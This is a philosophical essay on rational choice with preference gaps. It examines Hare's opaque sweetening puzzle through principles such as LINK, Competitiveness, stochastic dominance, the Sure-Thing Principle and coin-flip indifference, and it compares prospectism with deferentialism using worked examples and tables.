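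Schoenfield uses an example with the same structure, adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A child is gravely ill. One of pills B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and you can't tell which is which. Pill A will cure him but will probably give him a mild headache. You should give him pill A, although you are sure that a fully informed doctor would not.

LINK is compatible with all of these verdicts. You are not certain that pill B will do better than pill A, nor that it won't, so the principle does not apply. A defender could therefore narrow the second premise. In Chancy Sugar, you are certain that your informed self is not indifferent, but it would have opposite preferences depending on how the coin landed. The same goes for the bets and the pills. In Hare's game, your informed self lacks a preference for the right box over the left however the coin landed.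 The narrower premise could be that you may copy your informed self's attitude to a particular pair of options if it would have no preference between them in any state. None of these cases would refute that.

Francis and Gustafsson would ask why lack of preference should be special in this way. You lack a preference between the lawyer's life and the poet's because pay favours one and fulfilment favours the other. Pay therefore favours one box and fulfilment the other, and the coin determines which box each favours. So although you lack a preference however the coin lands, the considerations reverse between heads and tails, just as your preferences do in Chancy Sugar. If the reversal there leaves you indifferent between the gambles, a critic will think that the reversal here leaves only the dollar to decide between them. A defender has to hold that considerations which don't add up to a preference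 in any state cannot be offset against each other across states.

### Should rationality ask for more than concern for value does?

Schoenfield defends LINK without appealing to a better-informed self. She starts from the purpose of expected value. Someone who cares about good outcomes is interested in expected value only because it helps her bring them about when she doesn't know what her actions will lead to. When she knows that neither of two options will lead to anything better than the other, her concern for value doesn't support requiring one of them. Schoenfield says that a theory that still requires one has an "expected-value fetish". She compares it to a doctor who tells you to eat spinach instead of kale although neither will make you healthier than the other. This advice goes beyond the doctor's job, which was to advise you about health.

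Her main example is a version of Hare's game about charity. You have money to give either to a programme that would serve fifty more free meals a day to homeless people or to a new arts programme in a low-income school. You have no personal ties to either and have made no promises. Neither gift is better than the other, and a small improvement to either would not change that. You must deliver the cash by car. One office is to the east and the other to the west, and you have forgotten which is which. As you set off, you see a man with a heavy suitcase walking east on a hot day, and you could give him a lift.

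Helping the traveller is an improvement whichever office lies to the east, so going east has the higher expected value on every function in the set, for the same reason that the right box does. Under the rule Schoenfield calls Unanimity, you ought to choose the option with the highest expected value on every function, so you must go east. LINK permits you to go west, because you know that going east won't bring about anything better. Schoenfield therefore rejects Unanimity, along with prospectism and every other rule she knows philosophers have endorsed for such cases.

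Many people feel that you should help the traveller. Schoenfield replies that intuitions about the case vary and that we can explain this one without supposing that you must go east. Perhaps going west would reveal a bad character, or going east would have more moral worth. The feeling may also be a habit from ordinary cases, where two unknown outcomes might be equally good apart from an improvement to one of them, and the improvement should then decide. She thinks you have a reason to take the sugar unless you know that the two outcomes are on a par.

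She also adds a reply to Hare's argument from considerations, which holds that every reason for going west is also a reason for going east. That depends on how you count reasons. "I might help the meals programme or the arts programme" is a reason for going in either direction, but "I would help whichever programme is in the west" is a reason only for going west. She also cites the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argued that gaining a new reason to do something can weaken the reasons you already had for it. The point about counting is not very persuasive, because a defender of the bonus can reply that going east would help whichever programme is in the east, and the traveller still tips the balance.

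The conflict also remains if, as some philosophers hold, it is merely indeterminate which gift is better. Unanimity would then make it determinately true that you ought to go east, even though you are certain that neither option is determinately better. Schoenfield finds this equally odd.

Francis and Gustafsson agree that decision theory should serve our preferences over final outcomes, but deny that this supports refusing the bonus. They consider more precise versions of the idea that might support refusal. One is that you should maximize your chance of ending up with the outcome you prefer, but they reject this because it is sometimes reasonable to take a 40 per cent chance of a large prize. Another is that you should add up how much better one option does than the other in each state, weighted by probability, and count a state as neutral if you have no preference between the outcomes.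 This allows you to refuse the dollar, but they argue that it also leads to a cycle of preferences. They prefer to say that whatever favours a gamble must come from considerations that favour its outcomes. Concern for outcomes then supports taking the dollar, as in their example of the lawyer and the poet. They turn Schoenfield's charge around and say that Statewise Maximality involves an "overall-ranking fetish", since it requires you to care whether an outcome is preferred overall and ignore the features that would make you prefer it.

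The doctor's advice in the spinach example seems pointless because we imagine that nothing about health favours either vegetable. Suppose instead that one is better for your heart and the other for your bones, and neither is healthier overall. The doctor has one of each in two sealed bags, doesn't know which is which, and has put a vitamin tablet in one. Recommending the bag with the tablet now looks like good medical advice. Schoenfield could reply that, whichever bag you take, you still won't be healthier than you would have been with the other. That is true, and it is her strongest point, but it no longer seems obvious that a doctor who cares about your health should be silent.

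### The analogy with dominance

Bales and colleagues also support Competitiveness by comparing it with the dominance principle, one of the least controversial principles of rational choice. In Robert Nozick's version, you should choose one action over another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The paper's example shows why an agent with preference gaps might want a broader principle.

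| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | A+ | A+ |
| Option 2 | A | B |

You prefer option 1 in state X and have a gap in state Y. Ordinary dominance does not settle the choice, because A+ is neither better than B nor equal to it. Bales and colleagues have the intuition that you must still take option 1, and they explain it with a principle they call Strong Competitiveness: if some of your options are competitive and others are not, you must choose a competitive one. Option 1 is competitive because it is never worse, while option 2 is worse in state X. They think Strong Competitiveness is at least as plausible as Nozick's principle, and that Competitiveness, which only permits choosing a competitive option, is simpler and more compelling still.

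Doody argues in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that the analogy between equally good options and options with a preference gap fails in the kind of case Hare's puzzle involves. If two options are equally good in every state, they give you the same thing in every respect that matters to you, so you may take one if you may take the other. If there is a gap in every state, the options do not give you the same thing, so the fact that you may take one does not show that you may take the other. Doody does not conclude that the never-worse principle is false. He has some sympathy for defending it by what you can know about how your options compare, but he thinks that defence falls short too.

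Strong Competitiveness doesn't help with the puzzle either. Both of Hare's boxes are competitive, so the principle doesn't apply, and someone could accept it and still insist that you take the dollar. Doody notes that neither principle follows from the other, and he rejects Strong Competitiveness.

There is good reason to reject Strong Competitiveness. Suppose A and B are two careers and state X has a probability of one in a million. Option 1 gives you A+ for certain, and option 2 gives you B unless X occurs, in which case it gives you A. Strong Competitiveness forbids you to choose option 2 because of a one-in-a-million chance that you would end up a dollar worse off than with option 1. But if you have a preference gap between the two careers, even a certain extra dollar isn't supposed to settle the choice.

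Deferentialism permits option 2 in this example even when the two states are equally likely. Using *u2* in both states, option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Prospectism also permits option 2, since this calculation uses the same function in both states. Bales and colleagues count the conflict with Strong Competitiveness as a reservation about deferentialism, but on this point both rules seem more sensible than Strong Competitiveness.

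### Three gambles in a circle

Strong Competitiveness applies to a whole menu of options. Its pairwise form, which Francis and Gustafsson call Strict Statewise Maximality, says that you must prefer one gamble to another if you prefer its outcome in some state and the other's outcome in none. They show that this leads to a cycle among three gambles over three equally likely states if you prefer A+ to A and have gaps between B and each of them.

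| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

The proof compares the gambles two at a time:

- G1 and G2: you prefer A+ to A in state 1, and you have gaps in states 2 and 3. So you must prefer G1 to G2.
- G2 and G3: you prefer A+ to A in state 2, and you have gaps in states 1 and 3. So you must prefer G2 to G3.
- G3 and G1: you prefer A+ to A in state 3, and you have gaps in states 1 and 2. So you must prefer G3 to G1.

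An agent with these preferences could start with G3, pay a little to swap it for G2, pay again to swap that for G1, and pay once more to get G3 back. The three gambles also have the same prospect, equal chances of A+, A and B, so anyone who judges gambles by their prospects will be indifferent between them. Francis and Gustafsson conclude that Strict Statewise Maximality is false if such gaps are rational.

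The menu form avoids an outright contradiction when you can choose among all three gambles. Each is worse than one of the others in some state, so none is competitive and Strong Competitiveness requires nothing. But when the gambles are offered two at a time, it requires you to take G1 over G2, G2 over G3 and G3 over G1, which is enough to produce the costly round trip.

The never-worse principle avoids the cycle. It implies only that you need not prefer G2 to G1, G3 to G2, or G1 to G3. An agent who is indifferent between all three gambles, or who has preference gaps between them, uses all three permissions without having cyclic preferences.

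Francis and Gustafsson doubt that this escape works, because the reasoning that supports the weak principle also supports the strict one. If you may refuse the dollar because states in which you have no preference are neutral, then a gamble that is better in one state and neutral in the rest should be better overall, and the cycle returns. This is a serious problem for that defense of refusal. It also somewhat weakens Schoenfield's argument, even though LINK does not apply to the three gambles, because someone concerned only with getting better outcomes would seem to have a reason to prefer G1 to G2: G1 might do better and is certain not to do worse.

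But you can accept the never-worse principle without treating gaps as neutral, as deferentialism does. In state 1, G1 is ahead of G2 by 1 on either function. If you use *u2* in state 2 and *u1* in state 3, G1 is also ahead in those states, by 9 and 10. If you swap the two functions, G1 is behind by 11 and 10. Deferentialism therefore permits either gamble, and the same calculation applies to the other two pairs, so no cycle arises. The advantage of a dollar in one state is too small to outweigh what might be at stake in the states with gaps, just as a dollar added to one of two careers is too small to settle the choice between them. The cycle therefore refutes the strict principle but not the weak one. Francis and Gustafsson's direct case against the weak principle needs further premises, which they supply in a proof about coin flips.

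## Can it be proved from simpler principles that the bonus must be taken?

Anyone who thinks you may leave the dollar has to give up a principle that seems hard to reject. Doody shows this by adding a third option to Hare's game, the right-hand box without its dollar. Your host does not offer this option, but you can still compare it with the other two. As in the last section, B is in the right box if the coin landed heads, and A is there if it landed tails.

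| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box with the dollar | B+ | A+ |
| Right box without the dollar | B | A |
| Left box | A | B |

He then lists four principles:

- Neutrality: if two options have the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities, you must be indifferent between them.
- Strict Dominance: if you prefer one option's outcome to the other's in every state, you must prefer that option.
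- Sensitivity to Sweetening: if you are indifferent between two options and prefer a third to one of them, you must prefer it to the other as well.
- The never-worse principle: if in no state do you prefer the other option's outcome, you need not prefer the other option.

Without the dollar, the right box offers the same even chance of A and B as the left box, so by Neutrality you must be indifferent between them. The dollar improves the right box however the coin landed, so by Strict Dominance you must prefer the right box with the dollar to the right box without it. Sensitivity to Sweetening then requires you to prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box. But you don't prefer B+ to A or A+ to B, so by the never-worse principle you need not prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box. No theory that allows preference gaps can therefore include all four principles.

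Few people would want to reject Strict Dominance, since it applies only when you know that one option will turn out better than the other. Sensitivity to Sweetening is almost as hard to reject. Doody treats it as part of what it means to be indifferent, and the small-improvement test relies on it. The main candidates for rejection are therefore Neutrality and the never-worse principle.

Doody doubts that the contradiction can settle which of these to reject, because the best reason for accepting either one is a reason for rejecting the other. Neutrality is attractive if you think states matter only because they determine which outcomes you might get and how likely each one is. Defenders of the never-worse principle think states also matter because they affect what you can know about how your options actually compare. You know that, however the coin landed, you have a gap between the contents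 of the two boxes. On their view, you should therefore also have a gap between the plain boxes, not be indifferent.

Deferentialism, the rule that lets you use a different completion in each state, rejects Neutrality in this way. If you use *u1* for heads and *u2* for tails, the left box is worth 10 and the plain right box 0. If you swap the functions, the values are reversed. Rejecting Neutrality is no extra commitment for deferentialists, because they already hold that it matters how the items are distributed between heads and tails. An argument that puts any pressure on their view has to start from simpler choices, about which both sides might agree.

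### A better chance of something at least as good

Ralf Bader argues in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) that we should compare gambles by stochastic dominance even when some of their outcomes are not comparable. Russell explains the general idea in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* with a card game. Lottie can have a ticket that wins a scooter if a card from a shuffled deck is red, or one that wins the same scooter if the card is a club. The red ticket is not better in every state, because it loses if the card is a club. But it gives her twice the chance of the prize, so she should prefer it. We can see why by imagining a third ticket that wins if the card is a diamond. The red ticket wins whenever the diamond ticket does, and the diamond ticket has the same chance as the club ticket.

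Stochastic dominance is usually defined in terms of prospects. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it gives you at least as high a chance of getting something at least as good, and for some outcome a higher chance. You must prefer a gamble to any gamble it stochastically dominates. In Hare's game, the right box stochastically dominates the left.

| Chance of something at least as good as | Right box with the dollar | Left box |
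|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ | 50% | 0% |
| B+ | 50% | 0% |

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which proposes stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, also accepts this answer. According to Doody, Bader objects that the never-worse principle compares each option only with what you would have got by choosing otherwise, and ignores how well things could have gone. Whatever you get from the right box is better than something you were equally likely to get from the left box.

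The usual definition has a flaw that appears when preferences have gaps. Suppose T is better than both X and Y, X and Y are both better than L, and you have a gap between X and Y. Compare an even chance of T and L with an even chance of X and Y.

| Chance of something at least as good as | Half T, half L | Half X, half Y |
|---|---|---|
| T | 50% | 0% |
| X | 50% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 50% |
| L | 100% | 100% |

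The gamble on T and L passes the test, so you would have to prefer it however terrible L was. Russell gives an example in which this is clearly wrong. Inga wants to write in a café with good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. At Quixote's, she is equally likely to get both, good coffee in a crowd, or burnt coffee in peace. The Percolator always has both when it is open, but one time in three it is closed, and she would lose most of her writing day. If we set aside the one-in-three chance of getting both that the cafés share, the Percolator gives her an even chance of both or neither, and Quixote's gives her an even chance of only good coffee or only a relaxed atmosphere. The usual test favours the Percolator, although losing the day may be far worse for her than a crowd or burnt coffee.

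This mistake does not arise under prospectism. Suppose T is worth 12 and L −100 on every completion, while X and Y are worth 10 and 8 on some completions and 8 and 10 on others. Then on every completion, the gamble on T and L has an expected utility of −44 and the gamble on X and Y has an expected utility of 9.

The usual test goes wrong because it considers one outcome at a time. It measures your chance of doing at least as well as X and your chance of doing at least as well as Y, but not your chance of doing at least as well as one or the other. The gamble on X and Y is certain to do at least as well as one or the other, while the gamble on T and L does so only half the time. With money this never matters, because one of any two sums is at least as large as the other, so doing at least as well as one or the other just means getting at least the smaller sum.

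Russell proposes a better test. One gamble weakly dominates another if you can pair up their outcomes, matching equal amounts of probability, so that every outcome of the dominating gamble is at least as good as its partner. It strictly dominates the other if the other doesn't also weakly dominate it. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, this is equivalent to applying the usual test to sets of outcomes as well as single ones. The gamble on T and L fails this test, because L has to be paired with X or Y and is worse than both.

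The correction doesn't change the verdict on Hare's boxes, because each outcome of the left box can still be paired with its sweetened version in the right. The opposite pairing is impossible, since neither A nor B is at least as good as A+ or B+, so the right box strictly dominates the left one. But the correction does undermine a more general claim. According to Russell, Kenny Easwaran claimed, and Bader repeated, that whenever one gamble stochastically dominates another on the usual definition, you can rearrange its outcomes among the states so that it is at least as good in every state. T and L are a counterexample, because no rearrangement of their outcomes does this.

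The corrected principle requires less than prospectism. Suppose the right box has a 60 per cent chance of holding A. The left box then has a 60 per cent chance of holding B, but the right box has only a 40 per cent chance of holding B+, its only outcome at least as good as B. The pairing therefore fails, as it does at any odds other than even ones. Prospectism can still require you to take the bonus at 60 per cent if your gap is narrow. So Bales and colleagues' complaint that the advice depends on exactly even odds is true of stochastic dominance.

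Russell shows that the corrected principle is equivalent to the combination of dominance and what he calls Stochasticism. Dominance is the principle that a gamble certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good. Stochasticism is the view that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. Deferentialism satisfies dominance, but Stochasticism is essentially Neutrality, so a deferentialist who has already rejected Neutrality will reject Stochasticism too.

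*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* counts stochastic dominance among the most widely accepted principles in decision theory, and treats its conflict with the statewise principle as a strong argument against the latter. But much of the appeal of stochastic dominance comes from bets like Lottie's, where you can rank all the outcomes. The flaw in the usual definition shows that a principle can work for such bets and still fail when preferences have gaps. A deferentialist who accepted stochastic dominance only for gambles without gaps would not seem unreasonable.

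An appeal to Independence has the same limitation. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom that your preference between two lotteries should not change when you mix each of them, in the same proportions, with a third. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes it as stronger than stochastic dominance. You prefer A+ to A, so by Independence you must prefer an even chance of A+ and B to an even chance of A and B. You also prefer B+ to B, so you must prefer an even chance of A+ and B+ to an even chance of A+ and B. By transitivity, you must prefer the right box's prospect to the left's. But this derivation assumes Neutrality, because it treats an even chance of A and B as the same lottery whether you get A on heads or on tails.

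### Two buttons

In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) argues that any plausible theory that allows preference gaps and obeys the never-worse principle will violate transitivity. *Hard Choices Made Harder* sets out the core of the argument with two buttons. A fair coin has landed where you can't see it, and you can push a button marked "A". If you push it, you win A if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. If you don't, you win A on tails and nothing on heads. Since A is the only prize, your gap between A and B is irrelevant, and it seems obvious that you should be indifferent between pushing the button and not pushing it.

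With a button marked "B", you win B on tails if you push it and on heads if you don't. Again you should be indifferent. Now suppose both buttons are in front of you.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Push neither | B | A |
| Push only "A" | A and B | nothing |
| Push both | A | B |

If you push only "A" instead of neither, you gain A on heads and lose A on tails. The gain and the loss are equally likely, and they are the same size provided that you value the prizes independently, so that having B doesn't change what A is worth to you. So you should be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing only "A". If you push "B" as well, you lose B on heads and gain B on tails, so you should also be indifferent between pushing only "A" and pushing both. If indifference is transitive, you must be indifferent between pushing neither and pushing both.

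Now suppose you get an extra twenty dollars for pushing both. You must prefer this to pushing both without the money, and therefore to pushing neither. This choice has the same structure as Hare's puzzle. Pushing neither gets you B on heads and A on tails, while pushing both gets you A on heads and B on tails, plus twenty dollars either way.

The argument never uses Neutrality. In its place Doody uses a principle that he calls Orthogonal Equipoise, which is also a premise of a second inconsistency result that he directs against prospectism and its rivals alike. It applies when there is no state in which you have a gap between what two options would give you. You add up the advantages that option X might have over option Y, each multiplied by its probability, and do the same for the advantages that Y might have over X. If the totals are equal on every completion *u*, you must be indifferent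 between X and Y:

Σ *p*(S) × [*u*(X in S) − *u*(Y in S)], over states where X is better

= Σ *p*(S) × [*u*(Y in S) − *u*(X in S)], over states where Y is better

For the first button, both sides equal 0.5 × [*u*(A) − *u*(nothing)]. Doody thinks critics of Neutrality should find this principle easier to accept, because it compares the options' outcomes only within each state.

It does, however, compare the size of a gain on heads with the size of a loss on tails, and a deferentialist has to disagree with it there. Suppose that getting nothing scores −5 on both *u1* and *u2*. Then A is worth 15 more than nothing on *u1* and 5 more on *u2*, while B is worth 5 more on *u1* and 15 more on *u2*. If you use *u1* for heads and *u2* for tails, pushing "A" is worth 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 more than getting nothing for certain, and not pushing it is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 more. If you swap the functions, the figures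 are reversed. Deferentialism therefore leaves a gap between pushing the button and not pushing it, even though there is only one prize to be won.

This is much harder to defend than leaving the dollar in Hare's game. With these numbers, the rule lets you refuse four dollars to exchange a ticket that wins A on heads for one that wins A on tails. It can even permit Lottie to choose the club ticket, which gives her half the red ticket's chance of winning the same prize. Suppose the prize is A instead of the scooter, valued by *u1* if the card is a club and by *u2* if it is red. The club ticket is then worth 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 more than nothing, and the red ticket 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 more.

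A deferentialist could avoid these results for one prize, but not for both, by rescaling the utility functions. You could rescale them so that A was worth the same amount more than nothing on every completion, and the rule would then give sensible advice about bets on A. But if B were also worth a fixed amount more than nothing, the difference between A and B would be fixed too, so every completion would rank them in the same order and there would be no gap between them. Doody leaves open whether deferentialism entails Orthogonal Equipoise, but this shows that it can't do so for both prizes.

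Deferentialism can keep transitivity, though. Once you have assigned a completion to each state, every option has a single expected utility. If, on every assignment, X has a higher expected utility than Y and Y has a higher one than Z, then X has a higher one than Z on every assignment. The same holds for equal expected utilities. Because deferentialism keeps transitivity, it has to reject Orthogonal Equipoise.

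Doody thinks that defenders of the never-worse principle should reject transitivity instead. You could then be indifferent about each button on its own, as nearly everyone would be, and still have no preference between pushing neither and pushing both with twenty dollars. But someone could use these preferences to take your money. Suppose you are entitled to the result of pushing both, with twenty dollars. You don't prefer this to the result of pushing neither, so you might agree to swap. You would then pay five dollars to switch to pushing only "A" with ten dollars, because you are indifferent about the button and would still gain five dollars. For the same reason, you would pay another five to switch to pushing both with twenty dollars. You would then have what you started with, minus ten dollars.

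You could avoid the loss by refusing the first swap, which you were never required to make. Agents with preference gaps already face a similar risk, since they might swap A+ for B and then B for A. Doody argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is nevertheless more serious than the one against having gaps.

The button argument also needs prizes that you can have together and value independently. You can win two holidays, but you can't easily be both a full-time lawyer and a full-time poet, so there may be no outcome "A and B" for you to rank. Francis and Gustafsson found a proof that avoids this problem because no one in it gets more than one prize.

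### Four gambles and a worse outcome

Their proof relies on transitivity and Savage's Sure-Thing Principle. Under this principle, if two gambles give you the same outcome in some states, you should find one at least as good as the other if and only if you would do so assuming that none of those states obtains. Unlike Neutrality, the principle doesn't let you move outcomes from one state to another, so a defender of refusal has no obvious reason to reject it. Deferentialism satisfies it, because an outcome that two gambles share in some state adds the same amount to both, whichever completion you use there.

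Francis and Gustafsson call you coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if you are indifferent between a fair coin flip that gives you X on heads and Y on tails and one that gives you Y on heads and X on tails. You can be coin-flip indifferent between two things without being indifferent between them. For example, most people would much rather have an apple than poison, but if they had to let a fair coin decide which they got, they wouldn't care whether the apple came with heads or tails.

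The remaining premise, Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference, generalizes the example. If one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect you care about, you must be coin-flip indifferent between them. The premise does not apply to outcomes such as an apple and an orange, since each may be better in some respect. But poison is worse than both fruits in every respect, so the premise applies to each fruit paired with poison, and this links the two fruits.

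Let A be an apple, B an orange and C poison, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A | B | C |
| G2 | C | B | A |
| G3 | B | C | A |
| G4 | B | A | C |

The proof of the general result works for any three outcomes. With these three it runs as follows:

1. C is worse than A and worse than B in every respect, so you are coin-flip indifferent between A and C, and between B and C.
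2. G1 and G2 both give you B in state 2, so ignore that state. In states 1 and 3, G1 gives you A and C, and G2 gives you C and A. By line 1, you are indifferent between G1 and G2.
3. G2 and G3 both give you A in state 3. In states 1 and 2, G2 gives you C and B, and G3 gives you B and C. By line 1, you are indifferent between G2 and G3.
4. G3 and G4 both give you B in state 1. In states 2 and 3, G3 gives you C and A, and G4 gives you A and C. By line 1, you are indifferent between G3 and G4.
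5. By transitivity, you are indifferent between G1 and G4.
6. G1 and G4 both give you C in state 3. In states 1 and 2, G1 gives you A and B, and G4 gives you B and A. Since you are indifferent between the whole gambles, the Sure-Thing Principle implies that you are indifferent between these parts. So you are coin-flip indifferent between A and B.
7. In Hare's game, you are therefore indifferent between the left box and the right box without its dollar.
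8. You prefer the right box with the dollar to the right box without it, because it is better in both states.
9. By transitivity, you prefer the right box with the dollar to the left box.

Line 6 does most of the work. It gives you the instance of Neutrality that Hare's puzzle needs, without anyone having assumed Neutrality for things between which you have a gap. (The proof does need a third state. If heads and tails were the only logical possibilities, you couldn't construct the four gambles, so Francis and Gustafsson assume that there is some other possibility, such as the coin landing on its edge.)

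The Sure-Thing Principle has well-known critics, but the economist Maurice Allais's cases against it give no support to someone who wants to resist the proof in order to keep the never-worse principle and refuse the dollar. In those cases, many people care about an outcome that two gambles share, because it makes one of the gambles a certainty. Francis and Gustafsson think such preferences are irrational, but the proof is safe from Allais's cases whether or not they are right. None of the four gambles gives you anything for certain, and each offers the same one-in-three chances of A, B and C, so someone who likes certainty but judges gambles by their prospects would be indifferent among all four.

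Transitivity is the next candidate. Francis and Gustafsson concede that it may be less compelling if preference gaps are rational. They note that one of Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for it assumes that preferences have no gaps. They still find it more compelling than the principle that lets you refuse the dollar. Someone who denies transitivity here is indifferent between each gamble and the next, but has a gap between G1 and G4. Adding a dollar to each gamble's payout at every step causes the same sort of trouble as the buttons did.

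A deferentialist accepts transitivity and the Sure-Thing Principle, and so has to reject Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference. The calculation is the same as for the button marked "A", with C in place of getting nothing. The deferentialist therefore has to say that, even when a coin decides only whether you get an apple or poison, you may care whether the apple comes with heads or tails, and may turn down money because of it.

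Francis and Gustafsson call failures of coin-flip indifference infectious, because the relation is transitive. If you are not coin-flip indifferent between A and B, then for any third outcome, you can't be coin-flip indifferent both between it and A and between it and B. They conclude that denying their premise would mean throwing out reasoning from probabilities almost entirely, which seems a little too strong. If every completion values money in the same way, a deferentialist can still reason normally about bets that pay only money, and about bets between A and A+, which are always a dollar apart. But for anything whose value doesn't differ from that of its alternatives by a fixed amount, such as a career, a holiday or a parent's life, a bet on whether you get it can go wrong as Lottie's did.

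You might object that Commensurable Coin-Flip Indifference is so close to stochastic dominance that it assumes most of what the proof is meant to show. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the challenge to stochastic dominance came from cases with gaps, and their premise covers only outcomes with no gap between them. Someone whose only objection to Neutrality is that it overlooks gaps has no reason to object to the restricted version. This seems right, and it makes the proof a better argument than the appeal to stochastic dominance, because a critic now has to object to a judgment about apples and poison that most people share.

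Another objection concerns why we accept that judgment. We are indifferent about which side of the coin brings the apple because the apple is better than the poison by the same amount on heads as on tails. But if it makes sense to ask how much better an apple is than poison, and how much better an orange is than poison, it seems that we could compare the two amounts. There would then be no gap between apples and oranges, so the proof would work only for agents without the preference gaps it was meant to address.

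Francis and Gustafsson answer that these amounts need not all lie on one scale. An apple is better than poison to the same extent on heads as on tails, but that doesn't mean you can compare this extent with the extent to which an orange is better than poison. A set of completions can represent this. On each completion, the apple's advantage over poison has the same definite size whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the amounts on heads and tails cancel out. But the completions disagree about whether the apple's advantage is larger than the orange's.

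Under deferentialism they don't have to cancel, because you can settle the size of the apple's advantage one way for heads and another for tails. The never-worse principle gives you no reason to do that. It was appealing because, in Hare's game, you know you won't miss out on anything you would have preferred. You don't know that when you bet on an apple or poison, since one of the two tickets will turn out to have been much better than the other.

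## Can judging by prospects require a choice that will probably turn out worse?

It can, as a variant of Hare's game described by Doody shows. In Hare's game, prospectism requires you to take the right-hand box even though you know you will not prefer its contents to the other box's. In Doody's variant, it requires you to choose an option that will probably give you something you like less than what you would have had otherwise.

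Let A and B again be the ski trip and the beach holiday. As before, the right box holds B if the coin landed heads and A if it landed tails, along with a twenty-dollar bonus. This time, your only options are to pay $2.50 for the right box or let a fair die decide which box you get. The die has already landed where you can't see it. If it shows 1, you get the left box, which has no bonus. Otherwise, you get the right box for free.

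| | Heads, die shows 1 | Heads, die shows 2–6 | Tails, die shows 1 | Tails, die shows 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |
| Pay | B + $17.50 | B + $17.50 | A + $17.50 | A + $17.50 |
| Roll | A | B + $20 | B | A + $20 |

Both options give you an even chance of each holiday, so their prospects differ only in money. Paying leaves you with a certain $20 − $2.50 = $17.50. Rolling gives you a five-in-six chance of $20, which is worth 5/6 × $20 = $16.67 on average. If you value money linearly, and equally with either holiday, then every completion of your preferences ranks paying higher, by the value of 83 cents. Prospectism therefore requires you to pay.

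If the die shows 2 to 6, you get the same holiday either way, and rolling leaves you $2.50 richer. If it shows 1, rolling gets you the other holiday without a bonus, and you have no preference between that and what paying would have got you. So you never prefer the result of paying, and with probability 5/6 you prefer the result of rolling.

The exact sums matter little. In the first version of the case, in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, you choose between a certain 85 cents and a five-in-six chance of a dollar. Someone who enjoys risk might prefer the chance, but a small enough fee would restore the verdict for anyone who would take some certain sum below a dollar over that chance. In general, if the bonus is *s* and the die's bad result has probability *q*, prospectism requires you to pay any fee below *q* × *s*.

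| Chance of the bad result | Fees you must pay for a $20 bonus | Chance that paying turns out worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | up to $3.33 | 83% |
| 1 in 20 | up to $1.00 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | up to $0.20 | 99% |

So the probability that the required choice will turn out worse can be as close to 1 as you like, but the higher that probability, the smaller the amount by which the choice is likely to be worse.

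### Why rolling is easier to defend than leaving the dollar

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* defines one option as predominating over another if you prefer its outcome in at least one state and the other's outcome in none. Under the Principle of Predominance, you may choose an option that predominates over every alternative. Doody later used a more cautious principle, Never Worse, Likely Better. If an option is never worse than another and is more likely than not to be better, you need not prefer the other. Rolling meets the conditions of both principles.

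These principles only permit you to roll, whereas Strong Competitiveness would require it. They are also harder to deny than the never-worse principle. Neither box in Hare's game is ever worse than the other, so never being worse cannot favour either box, whereas predominance holds in only one direction. If someone later asks why you rolled, you can answer that you would probably end up with something you preferred to the alternative and could not end up with something you liked less.

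This matters because prospectists can defend taking the dollar in Hare's game by saying that you should do what you have most reason to do, and that you have no reason to take the plain box over the other. This defense lets them accept a modest principle that *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* calls Weak Link: if you know that no alternative will turn out better than an option, and you have some reason to choose it, then you may choose it. Weak Link captures much of Schoenfield's thought that rationality should respect what you know about how your options actually compare. But it permits you to roll, so prospectists must reject it.

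Newcomb's problem is one precedent for not always choosing the option you know will turn out better. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds a million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes is certain to get you a thousand dollars more than taking only the opaque one. Yet evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence of, recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. So it is at least controversial that expected utility theory always favors the option you know will turn out better. But this is a weak precedent for pay-or-roll, because your choice there is no evidence about the coin or the die.

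### What the bad result costs

A prospectist can do better by admitting that you have reasons to roll and arguing that other reasons outweigh them. Paying costs you $2.50 if the die shows 2 to 6, an expected loss of 5/6 × 2.50 = $2.08. But if the die shows 1, rolling forfeits the whole bonus and leaves you with $17.50 less than paying would have, an expected loss of 1/6 × 17.50 = $2.92. Paying is therefore better by 83 cents in expectation.

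Suppose both boxes held A. You would be choosing between A with a certain $17.50 and A with a five-in-six chance of $20, and you should pay. The original case differs only in that, if you roll a 1, you also get a different holiday, and the coin makes it equally likely that you swap skiing for the beach or the beach for skiing. It is hard to see how such a swap could be a reason to roll. A defender of rolling can answer that the swap removes a reason to pay, because once the holidays differ you no longer prefer the result of paying to the result of rolling a 1.

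The fee is like an insurance premium. Most people who insure a bicycle lose money by it, and few people think this makes insurance irrational. But the owner is glad to have the policy if the bicycle is stolen, whereas if the die shows 1, you will not prefer what you have to what you would have got by rolling. The two sides disagree about whether $17.50 can still count in favour of paying in that state.

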